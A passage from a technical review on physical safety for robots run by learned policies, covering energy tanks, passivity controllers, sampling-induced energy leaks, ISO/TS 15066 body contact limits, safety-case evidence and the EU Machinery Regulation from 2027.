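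On four real tasks with ten trials each, this retuning raised the successes of a Diffusion Policy from 20 to 29 and those of a fine-tuned OpenVLA from 24 to 31. Part of a policy's apparent skill therefore comes from its controller. In simulation, Yang and colleagues measured the net work the controller did on the hand. Depending on the task suite, it was 1.4 to 2.1 times the demonstration level before retuning and 0.9 to 1.3 times afterwards. This is rare direct evidence that imitating policies put more energy into a task than the demonstrators did.

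Lower stiffness does not always improve results, though. A competing rule that cut the stiffness to about a fifth succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts. The method also does not limit energy while the robot runs. Its energy model is passive by construction, but this does not guarantee that the robot is passive.

Better training can achieve as much as a better controller. In *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) divide failures into two kinds. In a precision failure, the plug misses the hole by less than a millimetre and presses on the rim. In a force failure, the policy fails to use the force readings and, for example, stops before the plug is seated. Without adding a filter, they changed how π0.5 learns small corrections and receives force readings, and its successes over five tasks rose from 78 to 132 of 200. Dong and colleagues'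 fast corrections likewise reduced the mean peak force on their single-arm robot from 15.1 to 11.8 newtons without any energy limit.

In Parés-Morlans and colleagues' tests, wiping a whiteboard was the one task that did not need force readings. The original π0.5 succeeded in all 40 trials without them, because a compliant controller with fixed settings kept the eraser on the board. When inserting a key into a hidden lock, the improved policy succeeded in 60 per cent of trials, but in only 5 per cent when the researchers replaced the force readings with random noise in training and testing. A filter can stop the robot from pressing too hard on the lock, but it gives the policy no information about when the key has reached the end.

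## Energy limits that were exceeded on a real arm

The proof behind an energy tank assumes that the controller knows the arm's motion exactly and responds without delay. On a real arm, measurements are noisy and commands take effect late. In *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control*, Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues tested an energy tank on hardware, along with another safeguard, a *time-domain passivity controller*, and their own method. They added up the energy that each let through.

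In shared control, a person and a controller move the arm together. Virtual springs pull the hand towards targets, and software changes their stiffness during the task. The comparison did not include a learned policy. It is still relevant to learned policies because the tank is the one Ferraguti, Secchi and Fantuzzi designed for variable stiffness, and filters such as PaCo-VLA's track energy in a similar way.

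### A stiffness jump against a hard surface

The arm had seven joints, and its controller ran 8,000 times per second. The tank could hold at most 1 joule. The time-domain controller adds damping when it detects that the controller has generated energy. With the new method, stiffening may add only as much energy to the spring in each control step as the virtual damper dissipates in that step. The method does not save unused energy for later steps. Dinc and colleagues' constraint sets the same limit when the virtual mass is constant. If the hand moves at 0.1 metres per second against a damping of 50 newton-seconds per metre, the damper dissipates half a watt. The switch from 300 to 1,000 newtons per metre at a displacement of 3 centimetres would then take about 0.6 seconds.

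In the start-up test, the controller requested a stiff spring while the arm was at rest away from its target. Half a second later, a programmed 10-newton force simulated a user's push. In the impact test, the arm followed a moving target until it hit a hard surface. The target kept moving for another half-second, which stretched the spring, and then the controller requested a sudden increase in stiffness.

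Mühlbauer and colleagues counted a violation whenever the energy stored in the arm and its springs rose faster than energy came in from outside. They added up the excess:

| Safeguard | Start-up test | Impact test |
|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 1.75 J |
| Energy tank | 0.036 J | 1.17 J |
| Time-domain passivity controller | 0.033 J | 1.01 J |
| New method | 0.002 J | about 0.016 J |

In the impact test, the tank prevented only a third of the energy that the unprotected controller injected. The new method also injected some energy, which Mühlbauer and colleagues attribute mostly to sensor noise, for example in the velocity signal.

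The tank's passivity proof allows it to release energy it stored earlier, but the test ignores stored energy and counts ordinary releases as violations. These figures therefore do not show that the tank broke its own guarantee. The same applies to a time-domain controller that keeps a running total of energy. The test's sum also never subtracts energy that the arm returns. The method that stores no energy was therefore bound to score best on this test.

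The arm's behaviour is a better argument against the tank. At start-up, the tank held enough energy to allow full stiffness at once, and the arm moved off fast. When a person later pulled the hand away and the tank ran out, the spring switched on and off at high frequency (*chattering*), probably because of the on-off threshold. When the tank is empty, the controller switches the spring off. A little energy from the damper then lifts the level above the threshold, the spring switches back on, and the tank soon empties again. Both behaviours can occur even when the passivity proof is valid.

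The new method also has drawbacks. An arm at rest dissipates no energy, so it can't stiffen and doesn't start to move until someone pushes it. For the impact test, Mühlbauer and colleagues had to give it an initial 0.2 joules, released at no more than 0.3 watts. When they requested a jump in stiffness against the surface, it was delayed about two seconds, until the arm moved again. This may reassure a user who is holding the arm, but a policy working alone can't rely on anyone to push the arm.

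Their energy accounting also allows energy added by moving the target, so a policy could keep driving the target into the surface at constant stiffness without any violation.

### Energy that leaks between samples

Much of the theory of sampled contact comes from *haptic devices*, motorised handles that let a user feel simulated objects. The standard test object is a *virtual wall*, a simulated spring that pushes back once the handle crosses a line. Weir and Colgate explain in *Stability of Haptic Displays* why even a spring with constant stiffness is not passive when a computer simulates it.

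The computer measures the position once per step of length $T$ and holds the force constant until the next measurement. If the handle moves into the wall at speed $v$, it travels $vT$ during the step, but the force doesn't rise with it. The user therefore does slightly too little work on the way in. On the way out the force falls too late, and the wall pushes slightly too hard. The error has the same size in both directions and always favours the user:

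$$E_{\text{leak}} = \tfrac12 K (vT)^2.$$

Friction in the mechanism, with damping coefficient $b$, absorbs $bv^2T$ in the same step. It covers the leak if $b$ is at least $KT/2$. For a wall that also has a virtual damper $B$, computed from the change in measured position, Colgate and Schenkel proved in 1997 that the device is passive if and only if

$$b > \frac{KT}{2} + |B|.$$

At 1,000 newtons per metre and 1,000 steps per second, the first term is only 0.5 newton-seconds per metre.

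The second term looks odd, since it means that adding virtual damping makes passivity harder to achieve. Roberts, Moore and Colgate, in *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound*, supply a rigorous proof of the condition and a simpler formula that explains this. For a vibration of frequency $f$, the requirement is

$$b > \frac{KT}{2} - B\cos(2\pi f T).$$

In slow motion the cosine is close to 1, and the virtual damper opposes the motion. Above a quarter of the sampling rate the cosine is negative, because the damper reacts so late that it pushes with the motion. Critical damping for a 3-kilogram hand on this spring requires a $B$ of about 110 newton-seconds per metre, so the hand is passive only if its physical damping also exceeds 110. With less physical damping, something could draw energy from the hand, but only by vibrating it more than about 250 times per second. A 3-kilogram mass vibrates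 that fast only against a contact stiffness of over 7 million newtons per metre.

With delay, the problem can occur with ordinary objects. If each force arrives five steps late, the damper starts to add energy at about 42 vibrations per second. A 3-kilogram hand vibrates at that frequency against a surface with a stiffness of about 200,000 newtons per metre. For a delay of $n$ whole steps, Roberts and colleagues give $(2n+1)KT/2 + B$ as a safe value for the physical damping. If the user or object can itself generate energy, like the mass with negative damping, the device needs extra damping of the same size.

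Position sensors cause another energy leak, because the hand can move by one sensor increment $\Delta$ before the measured position changes. Dry friction, which resists motion with the same force $f_c$ at any speed, offsets this leak if the stiffness $K$ satisfies $K \le 2f_c/\Delta$. For a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and an increment of 0.05 millimetres, 0.025 newtons of friction is enough, so this condition is usually easy to meet.

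The same increment does more harm through the velocity estimate. When the reading changes by 0.05 millimetres in one step, a controller running at 1,000 steps per second computes a speed of 0.05 metres per second, and one running at 8,000 computes 0.4. With a virtual damping of 110, those speeds produce force jumps of 5.5 and 44 newtons. Faster sampling therefore makes the velocity estimate worse, even though it shrinks the leak from the spring. Engineers smooth the estimate with a filter, which also delays it. A simple filter that cuts off at 100 hertz, the setting in the comparison of the three safeguards, delays slow signals by about 1.6 milliseconds.

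More accurate energy accounting solves only part of this. The energy count in Zanella and colleagues' tank already includes the leak. *A novel theory for sampled data system passivity* describes a way to couple a simulated object to a real device that preserves passivity at any sampling time. But a controller that calculates each step's energy from the measured motion has the total only after the step ends, so any correction has to wait until the next step.

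### A slow policy above a fast loop

Learned policies often issue ten commands per second or fewer. If the spring force itself also changes only ten times per second, $T$ is 0.1 seconds, and the sampled-wall condition would require 50 newton-seconds per metre of physical damping for a 1,000-newton-per-metre spring. At a hand speed of 0.1 metres per second, such a loop leaks energy at half a watt.

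Most policies instead send a rest position or a stiffness to an impedance controller, which recomputes the force from a fresh position reading perhaps a thousand times per second. Between commands, the hand acts as if attached to an ordinary sampled spring, and the leak at the same speed is 0.005 watts. The policy adds its energy when the command changes, and a controller can calculate that amount before carrying out the command instead of reacting afterward.

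*Ultimate Passivity* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method built for slowly updated targets. The method moves each new target as close to the requested one as the available energy allows.

A slow outer loop can still cause instability when the inner loop is fast. A policy that reads the contact force and moves the rest position in response creates a second feedback loop, which runs at the policy's own rate. *Dynamics of digital force control* describes a physiotherapy robot in which a force-control loop runs on top of commercial position controllers, and the force loop's low sampling rate "causes serious stability problems." Applying the sampled-wall condition to the inner loop alone would not have revealed these problems.

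### Adding damping when energy appears

A time-domain passivity controller needs no model of the device or the object. Hannaford, Ryu and colleagues (2002) describe its two parts in *Testing Time Domain Passivity Control of Haptic Enabled Systems*. The *passivity observer* multiplies force by velocity at every step and adds the result to a running total $E$. The result counts as positive when energy flows into the controlled system, so a negative total means the system has given out more energy than it received.

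The *passivity controller* then adds a damper just strong enough to absorb the deficit within one step:

$$\alpha = \frac{-E}{T v^2}, \qquad \text{extra force} = \alpha v = \frac{-E}{T v}.$$

With an energy deficit of 0.002 joules, a step of 1 millisecond and a speed of 0.1 metres per second, the extra force is 20 newtons. At 0.01 metres per second it is 200 newtons, the most that the haptic device in these experiments could produce. At low speeds, the controller therefore has to apply very large corrective forces based on a velocity that the sensor can barely measure. When Hannaford and colleagues had a remote-controlled arm slide slowly along a hard wall, the controller stabilised the contact, but its output looked like noise.

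Energy absorbed earlier can also delay the intervention. If the hand has been touching something that absorbs energy for a while, the observer's total is large and positive, and the system can generate that much energy before the total turns negative. Hannaford and colleagues tested this with a virtual block of 90,000 newtons per metre, for which the sampled-wall condition requires 45 newton-seconds per metre of physical damping. The handle kept bouncing without the controller and settled after about 13 bounces with it, but the controller did not act during the first eight.

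They then reset the total to zero whenever the force stayed below 0.2 newtons for 10 milliseconds, which indicates that the handle has left the block. The controller acted about 200 milliseconds sooner, and the number of bounces fell to about eight. The rule needs careful tuning, because some settings reset the total so often that free motion felt sluggish, and others never reset it. In a simulation the force in free motion is exactly zero, but a force sensor on a real arm always shows some noise. In *Experimental Studies on Improving Safety in Haptic and Teleoperation Systems*, Ware, Ye and colleagues monitor power at each moment instead of keeping a running total.

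The remote-controlled arm also shows how easily a test can miss an unstable contact. Without the passivity controller, it touched a steel wall at 23 millimetres per second and stayed stable. At about 120 millimetres per second, the same arm and wall produced a growing oscillation. In the sliding test, the contact became unstable only after 1.5 seconds.

### Allowing a temporary deficit

Constant correction makes a device feel softer or heavier than its designer intended. Guo and colleagues therefore let the energy total go negative temporarily. They call a system *ultimately passive* if its energy total never falls below a fixed lower limit and is non-negative in the long run. Their controller normally does not intervene. When the total is about to cross the lower limit, the controller switches to a conservative setting with a fixed amount of extra damping and sometimes extra mass. It switches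 back once the total rises above an upper limit.

They first tried this on an admittance device with a virtual mass of only 0.24 kilograms. When the operator tensed the arm holding the handle, the device began to oscillate. A time-domain passivity controller could not stop it, because the device took about 6 milliseconds to carry out a velocity command and the computed damping arrived out of phase with the force. Only the limits of the force sensor and the speed command bounded the oscillation. The new controller stopped it because a fixed damper doesn't depend on a new calculation at every step. An energy tank combined with an oscillation detector also stopped it.

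In a second test, the operator tensed the arm briefly three times and then once for about two seconds. The tank controller made the handle heavier all four times. Guo and colleagues' controller, with a lower energy limit of −2 joules, made it heavier only during the long episode. On an impedance device with a virtual wall of 7,000 newtons per metre, the time-domain controller softened the wall at almost every contact. Guo and colleagues' controller softened it at 4 of 27 contacts with a lower limit of zero, and only once in five seconds with a limit of −0.1 joules.

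The permitted deficit departs less from passivity than the name suggests, since a tank that starts with 2 joules permits the same deficit. But the tank's limit holds whatever the robot touches, while Guo and colleagues' proof assumes that the conservative setting will bring the total back above zero within a finite time. In the first test, the operator held the handle almost still after the oscillation stopped, so the damper dissipated little energy. The total recovered very slowly, and the device stayed in its conservative setting until the trial ended.

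The proof's long-run guarantee depends on leaving the conservative setting on permanently after a fixed number of switches, though Guo and colleagues consider a limit on switches unnecessary for tasks of finite length. They also warn that two ultimately passive systems are not necessarily ultimately passive as a pair, so an engineer has to analyse the robot and its partner together.

There is also no general rule for choosing the limits and the damping. On the virtual wall, a conservative damping of 20 newton-seconds per metre restored the energy total in 0.29 seconds, with a peak force of 12.9 newtons. A damping of 100 newton-seconds per metre restored it in 0.02 seconds, but the force peaked at 83.9 newtons, more than three times the sideways force at which PaCo-VLA's monitor stops the arm.

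## Human contact limits and what a passivity proof adds to a safety case

The peak force on that virtual wall, 83.9 newtons, is below the usual limit for a robot pressing on a hand but above the limit for a face. Both limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for robots that work among people. Of its four modes of collaboration, only *power and force limiting* covers physical contact between robot and person.

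The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations, includes the earlier contact limits unchanged as Annex M, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. The annex is "informative", so the limits are guidance rather than requirements, but Robotiq's *Compliance of the Hand-E Gripper with ISO 10218-2:2025*, a manufacturer's page, calls them the industry benchmark. The new edition also uses "collaborative" to describe only an application, meaning the arm together with its tool, workpiece and task, and no longer a robot by itself. A new policy on the same arm therefore probably needs a new assessment.

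### Limits for each part of the body

The specification distinguishes sustained contact, in which the robot traps or presses a body part, from a brief blow lasting less than half a second. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers, contains the same limits, along with the stiffness of the spring that stands in for each body part in tests:

| Body region | Sustained force | Brief force | Sustained peak pressure | Test spring |
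|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | none given | 110 N/cm² | 75 N/mm |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | none given | 110–130 N/cm² | 150 N/mm |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 75 N/mm |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 N | 320 N | 180–190 N/cm² | 40 N/mm |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² | 25 N/mm |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² | 10 N/mm |

Limits for brief contact are twice those for sustained contact because tissue tolerates short loads better. The head has no limit for brief contact, and DGUV wants the workplace laid out to keep the robot away from the head.

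A contact has to meet the force limit and the pressure limit separately. If an edge presses evenly on half a square centimetre of the back of the hand, it reaches the pressure limit of 190 newtons per square centimetre at 95 newtons. A padded surface spreads the load, so the pressure stays low and the force limit protects the deeper tissue. Under DGUV's rules for the back of the hand, the force limit is the stricter one above about 0.7 square centimetres, so more area doesn't raise the permitted force. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* therefore can't be right about this part of the body when it suggests that a robot may move twice as fast if its contact area doubles from one to two square centimetres.

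The pressure and force limits also have different origins. The pressure limits come from 100 volunteers who reported when pressure began to hurt. Each limit is the third quartile of their answers, so three quarters of them already felt pain at or below it. The force limits come from a survey of 180 publications and correspond to injuries too slight for the lowest grade of a medical injury scale. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (2022), call most of the limits preliminary. In a later project for DGUV, the research institute Fraunhofer IFF calculated possible replacements from impact and pinching tests on more than 100 people. In its report, the institute criticizes the existing limits as never verified on human subjects, which is fair for the force limits but not for the pressure limits.

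None of these numbers covers long cooperative contact, such as when a robot massages a person or helps them carry an object. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* warns that repeated loading during such contact can strain muscles and joints even when no single contact exceeds a limit.

### From joules to newtons

A spring of stiffness $k$ compressed by a distance $x$ pushes back with force $F = kx$ and stores energy $E = \tfrac12 kx^2$. If we eliminate $x$, the peak force of a contact that absorbs energy $E$ is

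$$F = \sqrt{2Ek}.$$

If the hand is treated as a spring with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, absorbing 0.5 joules produces a peak force of 274 newtons. This is just under the limit for a brief impact and nearly twice the limit for sustained pressure. Absorbing 6 joules produces 949 newtons, more than three times the brief limit. This second figure only indicates the scale of the danger, because a real hand would not compress by 13 millimetres like an ideal spring.

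Inverting the formula converts each force limit into an energy. The sustained limit corresponds to 0.13 joules for a hand, 0.03 joules for a face and 0.6 joules for the much softer abdomen.

By comparison, if a one-joule tank from the earlier examples emptied into a trapped hand all at once, the peak force would be 387 newtons. For PaCo-VLA's ten-joule tank, it would be 1,225 newtons. Much of the energy would usually go into friction or moving the arm, but a robot that put all of it into someone's hand would still be formally passive, because the passivity inequality allows this worst case.

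A designer could try to prevent such forces by making the energy allowance small enough. To keep the force on a trapped hand below 140 newtons, the arm's kinetic energy plus the energy in the tank would have to stay under 0.13 joules. A 3-kilogram arm moving at 0.3 metres per second already has that much kinetic energy, which leaves none for turning a door handle. An allowance large enough for useful work will therefore often be too large to keep the force on a hand within the limit.

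Energy is also a poor measure of pain. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* compares a needle and a foam ball that deliver the same energy but have very different effects. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft on contact with machines in general, therefore limits energy per area as well as force and pressure. It allows 0.18 joules per square centimetre for its mildest class of impacts, so one joule would have to spread over more than five square centimetres to stay within the limit.

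### Trapped and free body parts

When a moving arm hits something that can move away, only part of its kinetic energy goes into the tissue. Let $m_R$ be the arm's effective mass at the point of contact, $m_H$ that of the body part, and $v$ the speed at which they approach each other. At the moment of greatest compression both move at the same speed, and conservation of momentum gives the energy in the tissue as

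$$E = \frac12\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}\,v^2.$$

A trapped body part behaves as if $m_H$ were infinite and absorbs all the energy, $\tfrac12 m_R v^2$. The specification lists an effective mass of 2 kilograms for a forearm. By this formula, a 3-kilogram arm may hit a free forearm at 1.46 metres per second but a trapped one at 0.46, if the sustained limit applies to the trapped one. The permitted kinetic energy drops from 3.2 to 0.32 joules. The stricter force limit accounts for a factor of 4, and the lack of recoil accounts for the remaining factor of 2.5.

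*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* criticises the specification for using the recoil formula even with sustained limits. For the same arm and forearm, the formula allows 0.8 joules. If the forearm is trapped, the peak is 253 newtons instead of 160. How bad this is depends on how one reads the limits. DGUV accepts a short initial peak in a trapping contact up to the brief limit, here 320 newtons, as long as the lasting force stays below the sustained limit.

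If a robot cannot detect which body part it may hit, or whether that part is free to move, its speed must be limited for the worst case. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* calculates this limit for the Franka Panda, a common research arm, with an effective mass of 5.5 kilograms. If every contact might trap a face, the arm may move at no more than 0.10 metres per second. Engineers are unlikely to accept that speed for long, so they have a strong incentive to give the robot more information about its surroundings.

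### Capping energy and power

Raiola, Cardenas and colleagues (2018), in *Development of a Safety and Energy Aware Impedance Controller for Collaborative Robots*, limit both the energy and the power of an impedance-controlled arm. Along one direction, let $e = x_d - x$ be the stretch of the virtual spring. At every step the controller adds up the kinetic energy and the spring energy. If the sum exceeds a maximum $E_{\max}$, it lowers the stiffness to

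$$K = \frac{2E_{\max} - mv^2}{e^2}.$$

It then checks the power that flows from the controller to the arm. If this exceeds $P_{\max}$, it raises the damping to

$$D = \frac{K e v - P_{\max}}{v^2}.$$

Changing stiffness in this way destroys passivity, so Raiola and colleagues add an energy tank at every joint to restore it. Califano and colleagues had this design, among others, in mind when they asked why a command that is already safe should also be made passive.

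In the main experiment, a seven-joint arm moved its hand 30 centimetres to either side every four seconds. The controller kept energy within its 1-joule cap and power within its 2-watt cap. The average position error rose from 2.2 to 2.9 centimetres, and to about 8 centimetres while a person pushed the arm. Raiola and colleagues report energy, power and tracking error but no contact forces. By the formula above, 1 joule would still produce 387 newtons in a person's trapped hand. In an abdomen it would produce 141 newtons, which is acceptable for a brief impact.

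The power cap limits the power the controller supplies, but a moving arm can deliver much more when it hits something. A 3-kilogram arm moving at 0.5 metres per second carries 0.375 joules of kinetic energy. A trapped hand stops it within about 10 milliseconds, absorbing an average of 38 watts, and the contact force peaks at 237 newtons. Motors limited to 2 watts add only 0.02 joules in that time, so the cap barely affects the impact.

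The cap is more useful when the arm starts from rest while touching a person. At 2 watts, the motors take 65 milliseconds to put 0.13 joules into a hand, which is long enough for a monitor that reads the force 250 times per second to get 16 readings. At 100 watts, they take 1.3 milliseconds, and the monitor probably gets no readings in that time.

The two caps can also interfere with each other. Raiola and colleagues point out that a low power cap means heavy damping, which makes the arm lag behind its target and stretches the virtual spring until the energy cap also takes effect. Their stiffness formula has a further problem, because softening the spring removes only spring energy. A 3-kilogram arm moving at 1 metre per second already has 1.5 joules of kinetic energy, so with a cap of 1 joule the formula gives a negative stiffness, which pushes the hand away from its target. The test motion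 peaked at about half that speed, so the stiffness probably never became negative, but a person pushing the arm could cause it to.

Later designs tie the cap to the contact limits. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, change each command only as much as needed to keep the arm's energy within the limit for the nearest body part. Energy from a person's push also counts against the limit. They cautiously assume that the body part is trapped. But the limit can drop while the arm is moving. If a trapped hand replaces a free chest as the nearest body part, a 3-kilogram arm has to slow from about 1 metre per second to 0.3 before it touches anything. They leave a proof for such cases, and tests with people, to future work.

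*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* notes that the tank in *A Novel Safety Aware Energy Tank Formulation Based on Control Barrier Functions* allows a strict upper limit on power, but not on energy at the same time, which makes the design hard to check against ISO/TS 15066. In *A Task-Based Post-Impact Safety Protocol Based on Energy Tanks*, Califano, van Dijk and Roozing (2022) use the tank to detect collisions and departures from the task. An unexpected energy flow signals one of these events, and the arm then becomes compliant.

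### The safety case

A *safety case*, or assurance argument, sets out the claims that together make a system safe enough, the evidence for each claim and the assumptions behind it. For a robot with a learned policy, the usual kinds of evidence cover different ground:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | The policy does its job in the tested conditions | Force and energy, even in successful runs |
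| Peak force in tests | These contacts stayed below the limit | Other surfaces, speeds and versions of the policy |
| Passivity proof | Net energy through a named port stays within a stated allowance, for any policy | Force, pressure and speed of release; delay, sensor error and energy outside the account |
| Force monitor | The robot reacts after the measured force crosses a threshold | Force that builds up before the reaction; contact that the sensor misses |
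| Mechanical limits, such as weak motors, low mass and padding | A ceiling that a software fault cannot raise | Sharp tools and heavy workpieces that someone adds later |

Under DGUV's rules for force measurements, a limit on force or speed counts only if it is a *safety function*, with hardware and software built to withstand a single fault. Inspectors have to switch off all other limits or assume the worst values the robot can reach. An energy tank that runs as ordinary code, like PaCo-VLA's filter, would therefore not count in the measurement, even if its passivity proof is sound.

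DGUV also requires new measurements after a program change. This is manageable for a conventional robot, which repeats a planned path, so measuring at a few contact points is enough. A learned policy chooses its path from camera images, and retraining changes its choices. The safety case therefore needs limits that hold for any command the policy might send, and energy accounting helps establish them.

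Suppose safety functions limit a 3-kilogram arm to 0.25 metres per second and its motors to 2 watts, and stop the motors from pushing within 50 milliseconds of contact. The arm has at most 0.094 joules of kinetic energy at contact, and the motors add at most 0.1 joules. If all of this energy goes into a trapped hand, the force peaks at about 170 newtons. That is below the 280-newton limit for brief contact but above the 140-newton limit for sustained contact, so the arm must also yield after it stops. An arm that holds its position can keep a hand trapped. DGUV requires a way for people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

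This argument needs a limit on the energy that can reach the hand before the robot reacts. It doesn't need knowledge of the policy or, strictly speaking, passivity. A robot that receives 2 joules every second, like the table-wiping hand, would also pass, even though its total energy allowance is unlimited. A passivity proof adds a guarantee that contact with a passive object cannot feed a growing oscillation beyond a finite energy allowance. This is useful because a vibrating contact could invalidate an estimate that assumes a single impact. The proof supports the claim about stability, but the claim about force needs separate evidence. Some of PaCo-VLA's simulated trials exceeded force or torque limits without violating passivity.

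People are not passive, which complicates both claims. If someone swings a 2-kilogram forearm at 1 metre per second into a motionless 3-kilogram robot arm, the tissue absorbs 0.6 joules and the force reaches 219 newtons. The robot supplied none of that energy. Tracking the robot's energy output cannot prevent such an impact, though padding can soften it.

### Measurements before deployment

DGUV's test device is a spring with a force sensor, fixed in place. Adding a sensor for the motion of the contact surface would let engineers calculate the energy and power at the real contact. They should report the peak net energy the robot has given out since the start, which is a lower bound on the energy it had available. If that peak keeps rising in longer runs, there may be no finite limit on the energy the robot can give out. Measurements at the surface would also include the work that PaCo-VLA's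 energy account leaves out when its reference moves.

Tests of contact stability should vary the stiffness much more than the force limits require. DGUV found that changing the spring alters the measured force only slightly, so it often accepts force tests with the 75-newton-per-millimetre spring alone. One spring is not enough to test stability. A sensible range would run from the abdomen's 10 newtons per millimetre up to a metal fixture, with and without damping. Approach speed should vary too, because a slow touch can miss an instability that a faster one triggers, as with Hannaford and colleagues' steel wall.

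The standard DGUV procedure could hide fast vibrations. It filters the signal at 100 hertz, which shrinks a 200-hertz vibration to about a sixteenth of its size. This is harmless for a 3-kilogram arm on a spring about as stiff as a hand, because the pair vibrates at about 25 hertz. The arm can vibrate much faster against metal, so engineers should keep the unfiltered recording.

Delay is worth testing separately. Testers can increase the delay in the force readings and the policy's commands until the energy or force exceeds its limit. The margin is the difference between that delay and the longest one the deployed robot will have. Testing only the average delay would miss rare slow predictions, during which the arm keeps pushing. *Safety and Guaranteed Stability Through Embedded Energy-Aware Actuators* proposes moving the energy accounting into the actuators so that it still works if communication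 fails.

Human pushes are harder to standardise. A machine can first push the robot's arm away from its target, hold it there and let go, which shows how much power the stretched virtual spring releases. People should then hold the arm, first loosely and then tensely, because a tense grip set off the oscillation in Guo and colleagues' device. Testers should also record impulse. The 237-newton blow in the earlier example transfers at most 3 newton-seconds, while a steady 60-newton push lasting 0.3 seconds transfers 18 and is more likely to unbalance someone.

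If 300 test contacts produce no violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100 at 95 per cent confidence, assuming later contacts resemble the tested ones. In their survey, Zhang, Dai and colleagues call for standard measures of force and limit violations, and for more data on failures and near misses. With standard measures, laboratories could combine their results.

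### European law from January 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a page from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive, with no period in which both are valid. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* states that machines placed on the market up to 19 January 2027 must meet the directive.

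An outside body must assess conformity for six categories of product. A European Parliament summary lists among them safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* adds that machinery with such safety systems built in is also covered. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a certification company, notes that the term might cover only systems that keep learning in use, or also those trained beforehand and then frozen, as most learned policies are.

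The wording concerns safety functions, so the network's role probably matters. If a conventional monitor limits the force and a VLA only proposes motions, the VLA is arguably not a safety component. That would be much harder to argue if the manufacturer relied on the network to choose a safe stiffness. This is a practical reason to keep energy and force limits in a separate, non-learned layer.

The standards have not been fully updated for the new law. BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition of ISO 10218-2, has clauses on power and force limiting and on verifying the body limits, but its annex on EU law links those clauses to the old Directive. When the EU has listed a standard under a law, a product that complies with the standard is presumed to meet that law's requirements. Under the annex, this presumption applies only to the Directive.

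Many future uses of learned policies fall outside the standard. ISO (2025) excludes medical and healthcare uses, as well as places open to the public or to non-working adults, so it does not cover a robot that helps in a private kitchen. The robot's maker could still borrow the contact limits, but the pressure values come from healthy adult volunteers, and a kitchen may also have children or frail people in it.
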